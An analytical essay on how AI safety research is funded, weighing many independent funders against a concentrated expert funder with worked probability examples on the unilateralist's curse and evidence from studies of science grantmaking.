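The calculation also assumes that the funders decide independently. If all three instead follow the same referee's advice on half of the applications and decide independently on the rest, and she is exactly as accurate as they are, the any-of-three rule funds 57.6 good projects instead of 70.2. The two extra funders then rescue about 13 good projects instead of 25. If all three always follow her advice, the extra funders rescue none.

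A shared blind spot puts a firmer limit on what extra funders can do. Suppose 20 of the 75 good projects belong to a line of research that every funder dismisses, and each funder approves 45 of the remaining 55. One funder's results would look the same as before. Three such funders would back nearly all of the 55, but even a hundred would fund none of the other 20.

Sah and Stiglitz gave everyone in their model the same goal, so all disagreement came from incomplete information. Woods thinks funders also disagree about goals. In that case, they also disagree about which projects are good or harmful, and one funder may think a project was rescued while another thinks funding it was a mistake.

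### Which good projects went unfunded?

Caleb Parikh, then executive director of EA Funds, questioned whether many good projects were going unfunded. In the 2023 discussion he asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get funding in the previous year. He thought existing funders could already pay for so much that many of the projects they rejected were ones they considered harmful or saw little upside in.

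Woods answered that the most common case was a project that got some money but less than it needed. Another funder can help such a project without disagreeing with the first. She also thought other people should still consider ideas that a big funder found unpromising, because the big funder would often be wrong. This is a reason to expect that big funders miss some good projects, but it doesn't identify any.

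Thomas Larsen listed uses for more money, including higher salaries at the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit) and another organisation to test AI models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that effective altruists were spending $100 million to $200 million a year and could reasonably spend $1 billion if they had $10 billion in the bank and advanced AI was ten years away. His argument was about the size of the budget, and it is now dated because the field's expected giving for 2026 is well above that.

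Akash, who compiled the thread, pointed to people who never apply. Before FTX collapsed, its philanthropic fund let chosen individuals make grants on its behalf. Some people dismissed those grants because they thought the Long-Term Future Fund would have made them anyway. Akash replied that many of the grantees would never have thought to apply there. The major funders had not misjudged these people's proposals, because they had never seen them. A new funder that waited for applications might not see them either.

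Nobody in the reprinted exchange named a good project that had applied for funding and been turned down everywhere. Naming one may have been too much to expect, since rejected applicants have little reason to advertise their rejections and grantmakers keep applications private. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which Parikh's own organisation ran, soon provided something close to an answer.

Bergal (2023) explained in the grant report *April 2023* that the fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available. If the fund's scores were consistent over time, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022.

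*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, by Linch Zhang and Parikh (August 2023), describes the Long-Term Future Fund's decisions in more detail. One evaluator took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The fund supported projects whose average score passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and had risen to 2.9 by August.

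The Long-Term Future Fund wanted $5 million for the next six months but had only about $1 million in reserves and promises. Zhang and Parikh used invented grants, based on real applications, to show what the fund could support with each amount. For example, it could pay a recent machine-learning graduate $75,000 to work for nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher if it had $5 million, but would have to reject the application if it had $1 million. In November 2024 the fund published another such list of projects that it had narrowly accepted or rejected.

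These lists came with appeals for donations, so the fund had a reason to choose attractive examples, but they still show that its evaluators thought they were rejecting useful work. The fund already wanted to support these projects and could have done so with a larger budget, so the lists do not show that a second funder's judgement was needed. Mistaken rejections are harder to find in the fund's records because evaluators did not give precise scores to projects that seemed clearly above or below the threshold.

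The field has far more money now, but that does not show which projects miss out, which was Parikh's question. The fund gave out about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, in grants that averaged $34,600. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give less than half that total in 2026, though newer sources of small grants, such as BlueDot, may make up the difference.

### A small fund that moved first

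The clearest example of one funder making up for another's mistake involves Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that Coefficient was slow to act on the view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. By 2025 Coefficient was trying to catch up, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had been making independent grants in the area before Coefficient expanded its own.

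Coefficient wrote this to attract new donors, so it had a motive to praise other funders. But it didn't need to cite its own delay to do that, which makes the admission more convincing. Extra readers at Coefficient might not have prevented this mistake, because the delay came from how much the whole organisation was willing to spend on a type of work. A fund with its own budget did not have to wait for Coefficient to decide.

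How many projects AISTOF rescued is unclear. Coefficient names no research that AISTOF funded after Coefficient had rejected it, and some of the grantees may never have applied to Coefficient. The increase in Coefficient's own commitments in 2025 was about 12 times everything AISTOF gave that year. AISTOF could keep some work going during the delay, but most of the missing money arrived only when Coefficient changed course.

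Coefficient also mentions opportunities that it considers outstanding but that Good Ventures chooses not to fund. For example, some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy may not be a good fit for the foundation. If the foundation has already decided that these groups are outside its scope, they need another funder, and further review would not help them.

However, an extra funder does not always make a separate decision. AISTOF has also joined OpenAI, Microsoft and others in backing the Alignment Project, a British research programme with £27 million to give. According to UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, the first round had more than 800 applications and 60 grantees. The partners made the programme larger, but a researcher it turned down received only one rejection, and could in principle have applied to any of the partners separately.

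### Do later funders judge afresh?

A second funder can rescue a good project that the first rejected only if the applicant applies again and the new funder judges the project independently. Research on scientists' careers gives reason to doubt both conditions. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a large grant programme for early-career researchers in the Netherlands. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success, whether or not the person has earned it.

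They compared people who scored just above the funding line with those just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost the same, so a large difference in their later careers would probably result from the first grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the near-misses.

That gap could arise even if later funders didn't copy the first decision. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of ways to pay for science, attributes it to winners having more resources to seek further grants and to losers no longer competing. A funder who would have judged the losers fairly cannot help those who have stopped applying.

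Much of the benefit in the worked example could disappear if applicants give up after a rejection. If half of them stopped after each rejection, three funders who judge independently would back 55.8 good projects instead of 70.2, so the second and third would rescue about 11 instead of 25. A shared application like Nonlinear's would avoid that loss, because all the funders see the proposal before a rejection can discourage the applicant.

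Data from Britain's Medical Research Council suggest that earlier funding decisions may also influence later ones directly. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) examined 859 people who reached the last stage of the Council's early-career competitions between 2006 and 2016. Applicants who already had research income had about twice the odds of winning, even after the study adjusted for age, publications, citations and other characteristics. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 68%.

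An applicant's past funding may have given reviewers real information that citation counts missed. Still, winners went on to receive much more research money than similar applicants who lost, although overall they published no more and were cited no more often. Women who won did gain citations compared with women who lost. The pattern is consistent with funders treating a previous grant as a mark of quality, but winners may also have applied more often or from better jobs. Applicants who had entered one of these competitions before also had better odds, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who takes Woods's advice.

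The same data include a rare count of rescues. Of the 451 people rejected at the last stage, 45 (10%) won an early-career award from another funder, whereas in the worked example two extra funders rescue 56% of what the first one rejects. The British figure may be too low, because Stavropoulou and Viney lacked information on other major funders' schemes, and nobody knows how many of the 451 applied elsewhere. But most of them apparently found no replacement, even though they had come close to winning and worked in a field with several large funders.

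In a statement from the University of Amsterdam (2018), Bol drew on his results to ask whether funders should count earlier grants as a sign of merit at all. He also suggested that funders contact people who had narrowly missed out and encourage them to apply again. An AI safety grantmaker could do this without a new funder. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications most precisely when they were close to its threshold, so it already had a list of applicants to contact.

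## Do more funders let harmful projects through?

Asking for funding again after a rejection helps only if the project deserved it. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Claire Zabel objected to Kat Woods that a substantial fraction of rejected projects, though very far from all, seemed to her "harmful in expectation".

A project is harmful in expectation if its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, add up to more damage than good. A policy campaign with an 80% chance of doing one unit of good and a 20% chance of doing ten units of damage will probably go well, but its expected value is −1.2. A grantmaker should refuse it even with unlimited money, but a weak project with positive expected value becomes worth funding once the funding bar is low enough.

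Zabel gave no number or examples, so outsiders can't check her claim. One commenter under the reprinted thread pointed out that it is much easier to be confident that about a quarter of all applications are harmful than to know which ones. If a quarter of the 615 rejected applications in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* were harmful, that would be about 154, but an evaluator who had skimmed all 615 might believe that total and still be unable to identify most of the harmful ones.

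### What grantmakers are afraid of

Some safety projects might speed up AI without making it safer. Another commenter in the same thread argued that safety work that looks successful but is done badly only makes AI products easier to sell. The Long-Term Future Fund once rejected an application with endorsements and plenty of safety vocabulary because the fund's evaluators could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

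Policy work carries a different risk. The same commenter feared loud, poorly informed campaigns to slow AI down. Vague or impossible demands could create opposition that later extends to better proposals. Akash, who compiled the thread, guessed that more than half of the governance, policy and communications projects with a large potential benefit also had a real potential to do damage.

Small projects can do harm collectively even if none matters much alone. FTX's philanthropic fund paid for many projects that few people examined. One commenter suspected that together they had lowered the field's standards of reasoning, added to the hype about AI and alienated people whom safety advocates needed to persuade. Bad training courses could do similar damage by sending hundreds of newcomers into the field with the same mistaken ideas.

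These fears suggest another reason why the projects Woods most wanted to help had received only part of the money they needed. According to the commenter, funders sometimes deliberately limit a grant because a project's risks can grow faster than its benefits as it expands. A second funder who fills the gap would then undo that limit.

One reply in the thread objected to this caution, arguing that if dangerous AI might be only a few years away, funders should lower their bar and worry less about side effects. The commenter answered that careful work on safety standards was going well and that a clumsy campaign could ruin it. They disagree partly about how bad things will be if nobody acts, and evaluating a grant application more closely won't settle that.

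### The most optimistic funder decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the problem behind Zabel's objection. It arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone could each take an action alone, and each relies on their own estimate of its value. The person with the highest estimate then decides for the whole group, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

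One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, each funder's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The curse can therefore arise even when no funder is greedy or unusually optimistic.

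Suppose a project's true value is −1 and the error in each funder's estimate has a standard deviation of 1. A funder funds the project if its estimate is above zero. A single funder will do so 16% of the time. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

Real funders' errors are correlated, which weakens both the curse and the case for second opinions. If half the variance in the five funders' errors comes from something they share, such as the same referee, the chance that at least one of them funds the harmful project falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same errors, it falls back to 16%.

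Funders can also correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before funding it. To bring the chance that at least one of five independent funders backs the harmful project back to 16%, each must require an estimate of about 0.83 instead of zero. The table compares this rule with others and adds two good projects, worth +0.5 and +1.

| Who must approve | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Worth +0.5 | Worth +1 |
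|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, bar at 0 | 16% | 69% | 84% |
| Any one of five, bar at 0 | 58% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Any one of five, bar at 0.83 | 16% | 90% | 99% |
| Three of five, bar at 0 | 3% | 83% | 97% |
| Average of five estimates above 0 | 1% | 87% | 99% |
| All five, bar at 0 | Under 1% | 16% | 42% |

Five strict funders let through no more harmful projects than one lenient funder, and they still back more of the good ones. Stricter standards reduce good projects' chances of funding surprisingly little. Most of the reduction falls on modest projects, whose chance of being funded drops from over 99% to 90%.

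But the table assumes that every applicant asks all five funders. A strict funder rejects 43% of the projects worth +1, compared with 16% for a lenient one. If half of the rejected applicants give up each time, the five strict funders will together back only about 73% of those projects, compared with 84% for the single lenient funder.

The right bar also depends on what kinds of projects apply. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar for a case in which projects' true values are centred on zero, so harmful projects are as common as good ones. It is 0.54 for two decision-makers and 1 for four. If most applications are good, the bar can be lower.

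The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone. Funders who understand their position can protect themselves without speaking to each other. But they need a rough idea of how many others might fund a project, and a donor new to the field may not have one.

### Can funders warn each other?

The table's best results come from rules that use everyone's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their information and reasoning, and defer to the group if they still disagree. The group could hold a majority vote, or each person could back a project only if they think a majority would support it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting one member decide for everyone, for example the tallest.

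Always following the largest funder works much like the tallest-person rule. It removes the extra risk from having many funders but doesn't protect the field from the largest funder's own mistakes. A majority vote gives that protection. In the example, requiring three of the five funders to agree cuts the chance of funding the harmful project to 3%.

Woods planned something similar for the Nonlinear Network. She said in the 2023 thread that it would probably set up channels where funders could discuss applicants, so a donor could see whether many others thought a project was harmful. Donors normally have little idea what other funders think of an application.

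Several commenters doubted that funders would speak frankly about applicants. Negative opinions are often about the person. A funder may think that an applicant with a good idea is untrustworthy, or would handle it so badly that nobody could try again. If dozens of funders can read such a judgement, the applicant may well hear of it. The grantmaker gains nothing by writing it and may make an enemy. One commenter asked whether a leak would be so bad and suggested anonymous comments, but in a small field the details of a criticism may reveal who wrote it.

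Justifying a warning also takes longer than rejecting an application. Suppose the funding bar is 10 and an evaluator concludes after an hour that a project's value is almost certainly between −6 and 6. That is enough to reject it, so she moves on. She does not know whether the project is harmful, and to warn others responsibly she would have to keep investigating a project she has already rejected.

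One suggestion in the thread was a trusted intermediary who would know about every project the participating funders had rejected. A cautious donor could ask the intermediary about a project and be introduced to whoever had turned it down. Sensitive opinions would then reach only people who had asked for them, and donors who like taking risks would not get a list of rejected projects. The weakness is that a reckless donor won't consult the intermediary.

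Another commenter proposed a random screening panel, which would work even if no donor asked for advice. Three people would review each application before it went to the network, and if all three thought the project harmful, nobody else would see it. A split panel could pass the decision to a second one. If panel members judge independently and are as accurate as the funders in the worked example, the panel would block about 60% of projects worth −1, but only 3% of those worth +0.5 and 0.4% of those worth +1. The chance that at least one of five lenient funders backs a project worth −1 would fall from 58% to 23%.

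The same commenter suggested an alternative that would take less work. Each funder who read an application could anonymously mark it as beneficial or harmful, or decline to say, and the network would withdraw it once it seemed likely that a majority would think it harmful. But an optimistic funder might be one of the first readers and fund the project before the application was withdrawn.

By 2023, some grantmakers were already sharing information informally. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, but data protection and sensitive material made this hard for most applications. Manifund had checked with other grantmakers on only two of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it did not want to bother them. For a small grant, the delay from checking may outweigh the benefit of a warning.

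### Does comparing notes make reviewers too cautious?

Sharing opinions could also make funders reject too many projects. If any one of five funders can veto a grant, only 42% of the projects worth +1 get funded (last row of the table). Bostrom and colleagues regard such a veto as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Funders would accidentally create such a veto if each treated a single warning from a colleague as final.

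In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested how reviewers respond to other people's opinions, using 369 evaluators and 97 proposals in two grant competitions at an American medical school. The evaluators first scored proposals alone, on a scale that ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other. Most then saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. The researchers had invented these scores so that they could vary them independently of the proposals' quality.

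Evaluators lowered their scores by 0.73 points on average after seeing lower ones, but raised them by only 0.46 after seeing higher ones. In the second competition they also had to explain their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the substance of the proposal, often about weaknesses they had missed, while those who had seen similar or higher scores more often just said they trusted their first judgement.

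The difference between 0.73 and 0.46 is less certain than it looks, because evaluators who had given very high scores could not see higher ones, and those who had given very low scores could not see lower ones. Evaluators with middling scores could have seen either. Compared with people who saw scores like their own, they lowered their scores by an average of 0.63 after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger, 0.91 against 0.51, in an analysis that compared different reviews by the same person.

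Lane and colleagues also looked at the 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real opinions. Evaluators lowered their own scores in 40 of those reviews and raised them in 14. With the revised scores, four of the top ten proposals in one competition and two of the top five in the other would have lost their places. The researchers did not measure the projects' riskiness or track their outcomes, so we don't know whether the new winners were safer or better choices.

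AI safety funders might be affected more strongly. The medical school gave a fixed number of awards, so a general fall in scores did not reduce the number of winners. Funders with a fixed bar would make fewer grants. Funders are also more likely to exchange warnings than praise, since one who likes a project can fund it. Each funder could write down its estimate before asking anyone else, which would at least show how often talking to other funders changed a yes into a no.

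### What a later funder gets to see

Earlier rejections affect which projects a new donor sees, even if nobody mentions them. The best applicants have often already found funding, so a higher proportion of those still looking have been turned down elsewhere. Economists call this adverse selection. In the earlier example with 100 applications, harmful projects make up 25% of the whole pool, 43% of those that one funder has rejected, and 63% of those that two have.

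Several donors told an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had paid for projects because they were sure the fund would have, and they could do it faster. The fund had already rejected some of these projects, and the evaluator doubted that some of the others would have met its standards.

A new donor who reads only the application can miss what the fund knew. In one case, an academic described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the fund that such work was routine there. In another, the fund had paid the applicant before and received neither results nor an explanation. There was also credible evidence that some applicants had plagiarised, invented data or mistreated colleagues.

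A rejection can also mean much less, for example that the first funder had run out of money or that the project was outside its remit. The Long-Term Future Fund mainly rejected applications because it did not expect the results to justify the cost, which is a milder judgement than Zabel's. In at least one case, another grantmaker funded a project, apparently without the same checks, while the fund's evaluator was still looking into doubts about the applicant. As far as the evaluator could later tell, none of those worries came true.

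So a later donor needs to know why a project was rejected more than she needs to know that it was. She can check a reason such as "He never sent a report on his last grant" and decide for herself how much it matters. But if she relies on "It didn't meet our bar", she is adopting the first funder's judgement instead of forming her own.

The reasons may also become harder to find as grantmakers leave. *Closing the LTFF* announces that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers are stepping back and shutting it down. Some of them plan to continue making grants part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, and they will take their memories of past applicants with them. A donor who approaches the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may find nobody there who read the original application.

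### Who checks the largest funder?

Two people who answered Zabel in the 2023 thread objected to how funders use the harm argument. Larissa had grown sceptical of people who talk about other people's harmful projects, because the argument seemed to let a small group make the decisions when its record did not justify that. She added that the people in effective altruism she had heard make the argument most often had since done the movement the most damage. Kerry said that others had used the argument as a weapon to centralise funding in Open Philanthropy and aligned groups. He preferred to tell donors about the risk and trust them to decide.

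The arithmetic of the curse holds even if it serves the interests of the people who cite it. But the record of the people who filter projects matters, because filtering is only useful if they can tell harmful projects from good ones. Kerry pointed out that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI and had strong connections to Anthropic, two companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Anyone who believes that these companies make a disaster more likely must count the field's largest grantmaker among the funders of harmful projects.

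Having more funders would not by itself have prevented a mistake of that kind. Other funders can't block a harmful project that a dominant funder approves, and their own decisions can only add approvals. But they can criticise the project before the dominant funder decides, without depending on that funder for money. Woods expected her network to help in this way by revealing risks that the large funders had missed. This would be particularly valuable because a large funder can pay for a bad project at full scale, while a small one may only keep it going for a few months.

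Supporters of a more varied field also argue that a handful of funders who talk to each other are hardly unilateralists. The worked example supports this if the funders adjust their estimates in light of each other's. Suppose the five funders share their estimates and each moves halfway towards the group's average, but still decides alone. The chance that at least one backs the project worth −1 drops from 58% to about 20%, close to the single funder's 16%. Together they would still back over 99% of the projects worth +1, compared with 84% for the single funder.

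Too much deference can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, since mavericks who ignored their peers brought about much of what people now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession.

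Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. In grantmaking, the effect of adding an optimistic funder therefore depends on how cautious the existing funders are. If they reject anything unfamiliar, the new funder may correct for their excess caution, but if they fund almost everything that sounds promising, it will mostly add harmful grants.

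It also matters which funders talk to each other. The commenter who proposed the trusted intermediary was worried about entrepreneurs who were new to the field, used to taking risks in business, and likely to fund projects without asking what could go wrong. The commenter was not worried about Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy sharing a database. Counting organisations can miss these entrepreneurs, and it can also miss individual grantmakers within a single fund. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, an applicant with a harmful project needs to convince only one of the 40 or so people who approve quick grants, unless those people check with each other first.

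## What can a concentrated expert funder do that many small ones cannot?

Experienced grantmakers often know things about an applicant that a new donor would miss, and those on the same team can share what they learn. Supporters of concentrated funding think this knowledge is worth more than the extra opinions many small funders would provide.

### What a large team can know and do

Coefficient Giving's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have seen how they turned out. When a grantee asks for more money, the investigator can compare what it promised last time with what it did. Grantees may also tell a major funder things they would never publish, such as why a project failed.

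An applicant's former colleague may speak frankly to a grantmaker who has kept her confidences for years, but not to fifty funders she doesn't know. If each of them investigated the applicant properly, she would also have to answer the same questions fifty times.

A team with dozens of grantmakers can also specialise, so it can cover a wider range of work than a donor who reviews proposals in her spare time. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams cover one theme each, while a team that Claire Zabel launched in 2025 works out what to do if AI transforms society within the next few years.

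Expert grantmakers do much of their work before anyone applies. In active grantmaking, they look for a gap in the field, draft a plan for an organisation that would fill it, and search for someone to run it. Through Project Tailwind, for example, Coefficient looks for people who could found ambitious safety projects, many of whom it thinks work at the leading AI companies. Grantmakers also reshape the proposals they receive. They may suggest that an applicant hire for a role she had not considered, or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones.

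MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, shows how far a grantee can grow if a funder stays with it. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when some students were running it as a side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes cohorts of around 100 people several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A small fund could have made the first grant but would have struggled to pay for the growth that followed.

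Outsiders have to take much of this record on trust. One former Coefficient grantmaker says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. People give franker references in private, but that privacy also makes it hard to check how well Coefficient uses the references.

### Bigger grants and faster decisions

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding had more than doubled in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

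Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, lets Geoffrey Irving expand research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). To raise the same amount from ten donors giving $16 million each, Irving would have had to persuade all ten, and he might have had to wait for the slowest before he could start hiring. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

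These are Coefficient's own accounts of how much it gives and how quickly, and they do not measure results. Coefficient calls the dollar figures a proxy. Its best example of speed is the $10 million it approved in 12 days for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Tsimerman is a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and an unknown applicant might wait much longer.

Coefficient has saved time partly by needing only two people to approve a typical grant. Requiring fewer approvals also lets more projects through, both above and below the funding bar. Suppose, as before, that the bar is 10 and each person's estimate of a project's value has an error with a standard deviation of 3. If three people must independently approve each grant, a project worth 12 has a 42% chance of being funded, and a project worth 8 has a 2% chance. If only two must approve, the chances rise to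 56% and 6%. The real increases are probably smaller, because the second person relies on what the investigator has found.

Growth could also slow Coefficient down again. Berger wrote in March 2026 that he wanted it to grow without becoming too bureaucratic to change course or losing its willingness to bet on neglected and sometimes weird topics. A small fund can ignore an unusual idea with little effect on the field, but if Coefficient stops considering such ideas, they lose access to most of the field's money.

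### Are there too few grantmakers to go round?

The same former grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to 70 to 90. Coefficient's AI-focused teams alone had 43 people by November, so either the total has grown or the two counts use different definitions. If the field gives away $1 billion a year, each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers would be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million.

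Such a shortage is a reason not to investigate the same project repeatedly. Suppose the field's grantmakers can carry out 1,000 investigations a year and receive 1,000 applications, 750 of them good and 250 harmful. As in the earlier example, each grantmaker approves 60% of the good projects and 10% of the harmful ones. A single team could investigate every application once.

If the same grantmakers were divided among three funders, and applicants approached the funders in turn until one said yes, an application would again take about 1.85 investigations on average. The grantmakers could therefore deal with only 541 applicants a year.

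| Arrangement | Applicants considered | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 1,000 | 450 | 25 |
| Three funders, same total staff | 541 | 380 | 37 |
| Three funders, 85% more staff | 1,000 | 702 | 68 |

When other applicants are waiting, time is better spent investigating them than giving second or third opinions. A first investigation has a 45% chance of leading to a grant for a good project. The chance falls to 22% for a third investigation, after two funders have rejected the project.

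The last row shows how much depends on whether new funders bring new grantmakers. A new fund that hires three people away from Coefficient may leave the field with less capacity, because the three will repeat some of their old colleagues' work. But a fund that recruits people who wouldn't otherwise have made grants adds capacity.

However good its judgement, a central team also creates false negatives when applications arrive faster than it can read them. If 1,500 applications arrived in the same proportions, the single team would leave 500 unread, including 225 good projects that it would have approved.

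Something like this has happened at Coefficient Giving, where the former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that might have cleared the bar wait too long or be rejected, mostly because nobody could evaluate them properly. Coefficient also closed an open call for AI governance projects, partly to give its staff more time for active grantmaking. In its September update, it named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

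The growth of its technical safety team is some evidence that hiring helps. The team roughly tripled in size in a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team said the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If so, with more staff it could probably have found and made many more grants of similar quality in 2024.

But the team was judging its own grants. Few of the 2025 grants could have produced much by the time it made the claim, so "impact" must largely mean the impact its grantmakers expected. A team that keeps its funding bar fixed will tend to report similar expectations every year, because it rejects everything below the bar. The claim is therefore good evidence that the team found more projects it liked, but weak evidence that those projects did as much good as the earlier ones.

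An occasional grant evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doubted that a lack of grantmakers could explain the unspent money. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators recommend millions of dollars in grants after investigating groups like these for a month or two. He argued that if they do this well, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if they do it badly, SFF may be harming the field.

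The leader of one of Coefficient's AI teams replied that an organisation can do well and still have a funding gap. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, or its next project may fall below the bar for funding. It may also have made new plans since its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months. He added that Coefficient sometimes knows something worrying about an organisation that SFF funds. He also said that new staff would spend much of their time developing strategy and finding founders.

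His reply explains why Coefficient wants more staff, but it also supports the evaluator's point. If part-time judges can handle requests from established organisations, Coefficient's specialists will have more time for work that takes longer. This would be safer if Coefficient told the judges which funding gaps exist because it hasn't yet reviewed a request and which exist because it has doubts about the organisation.

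It is also unclear how rare good grantmakers are. The former grantmaker reportedly said that Coefficient needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six years of work experience. The team leader disagreed and said that four people he had hired during or soon after university had moved large sums within 18 months. If newcomers can learn that quickly, grantmakers may be scarce because existing teams have trained few people, rather than because few people could do the job. Experienced teams are better placed to train beginners, though even Coefficient needs more managers before it can take on many of them.

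### What happens when one expert can overrule the reviewers?

The US energy research agency ARPA-E is one of the few places where an individual expert's funding choices can be compared with the judgements of outside reviewers. It hires technical specialists as programme directors for three-year terms. Each director sets a goal, such as cheaper and longer-lasting batteries for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, but the director can recommend one with poor scores, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

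Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%, and 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million. For each programme, they worked out which proposals would have been funded if the same number of grants had gone to those with the highest average scores. Under that rule, 55% of the finished projects would not have been funded. The figure would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so their choices did follow the scores to some extent.

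When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that had divided the reviewers. A very high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, while a very low score did little to hurt them. Directors were also more likely to choose a proposal if a reviewer had called it "creative". A single grantmaker can therefore back a project that has one strong supporter and several critics, which is one of the advantages of having many funders.

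The projects with low average scores did about as well as the others on early signs of progress, such as publications, patent applications and private investment, but the estimates are imprecise. These projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead, the projects that would have missed out on funding were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That was one of 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

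We can't tell whether the directors chose better than the reviewers would have, because nobody observed what happened to the high-scoring proposals they rejected. The oldest projects were also only about six years old, too young to show whether any will transform the energy system. Kearney may also have a conflict of interest, since he is an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) credits the agency's openness and its directors' autonomy with encouraging risk-taking, but cautions that such features do not guarantee success.

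This study is still more relevant to AI safety than most research on science funding because it tests who should decide what gets funded. It supports letting a well-informed grantmaker overrule an average score. But it does not compare one funder with many, because all the money came from the US government and directors ran 33 separate programmes. ARPA-E's directors also don't stay long, so they have no long career at the agency to protect by making safe choices, whereas Coefficient's case relies partly on grantmakers who remember a decade of grants.

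Even experts with this freedom may not use it. The NSF lets its officers fund some unorthodox research without outside review. The Good Science Project, which publishes a newsletter about science funding, cites a 2014 report in *Science* that officers were spending only a fifth as much on these grants as some senior officials wanted. Many officers seemed uncomfortable deciding without reviewers.

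### Can a patient funder get better research?

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers unanimously opposed the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, and the NIH urged him to drop it. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. The project worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research that followed.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether scientists take more useful risks when their funder tolerates early failure. It studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation that funds scientists rather than specific projects. Most of the scientists in the study were first appointed for five years, and HHMI usually renewed appointments at least once. It gave anyone it dropped two more years of support. A typical grant from the US National Institutes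 of Health lasted three to five years and paid for a project with set goals.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed other grants, especially from the National Institutes of Health. After leaving out scientists without a close counterpart and adjusting for differences in earlier achievements, they estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers that reached the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also had 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The two groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years.

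HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The juries that chose them may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The study suggests that patient, flexible funding helps talented scientists, but it can't fully separate the effect of patience from the effects of larger budgets or selection.

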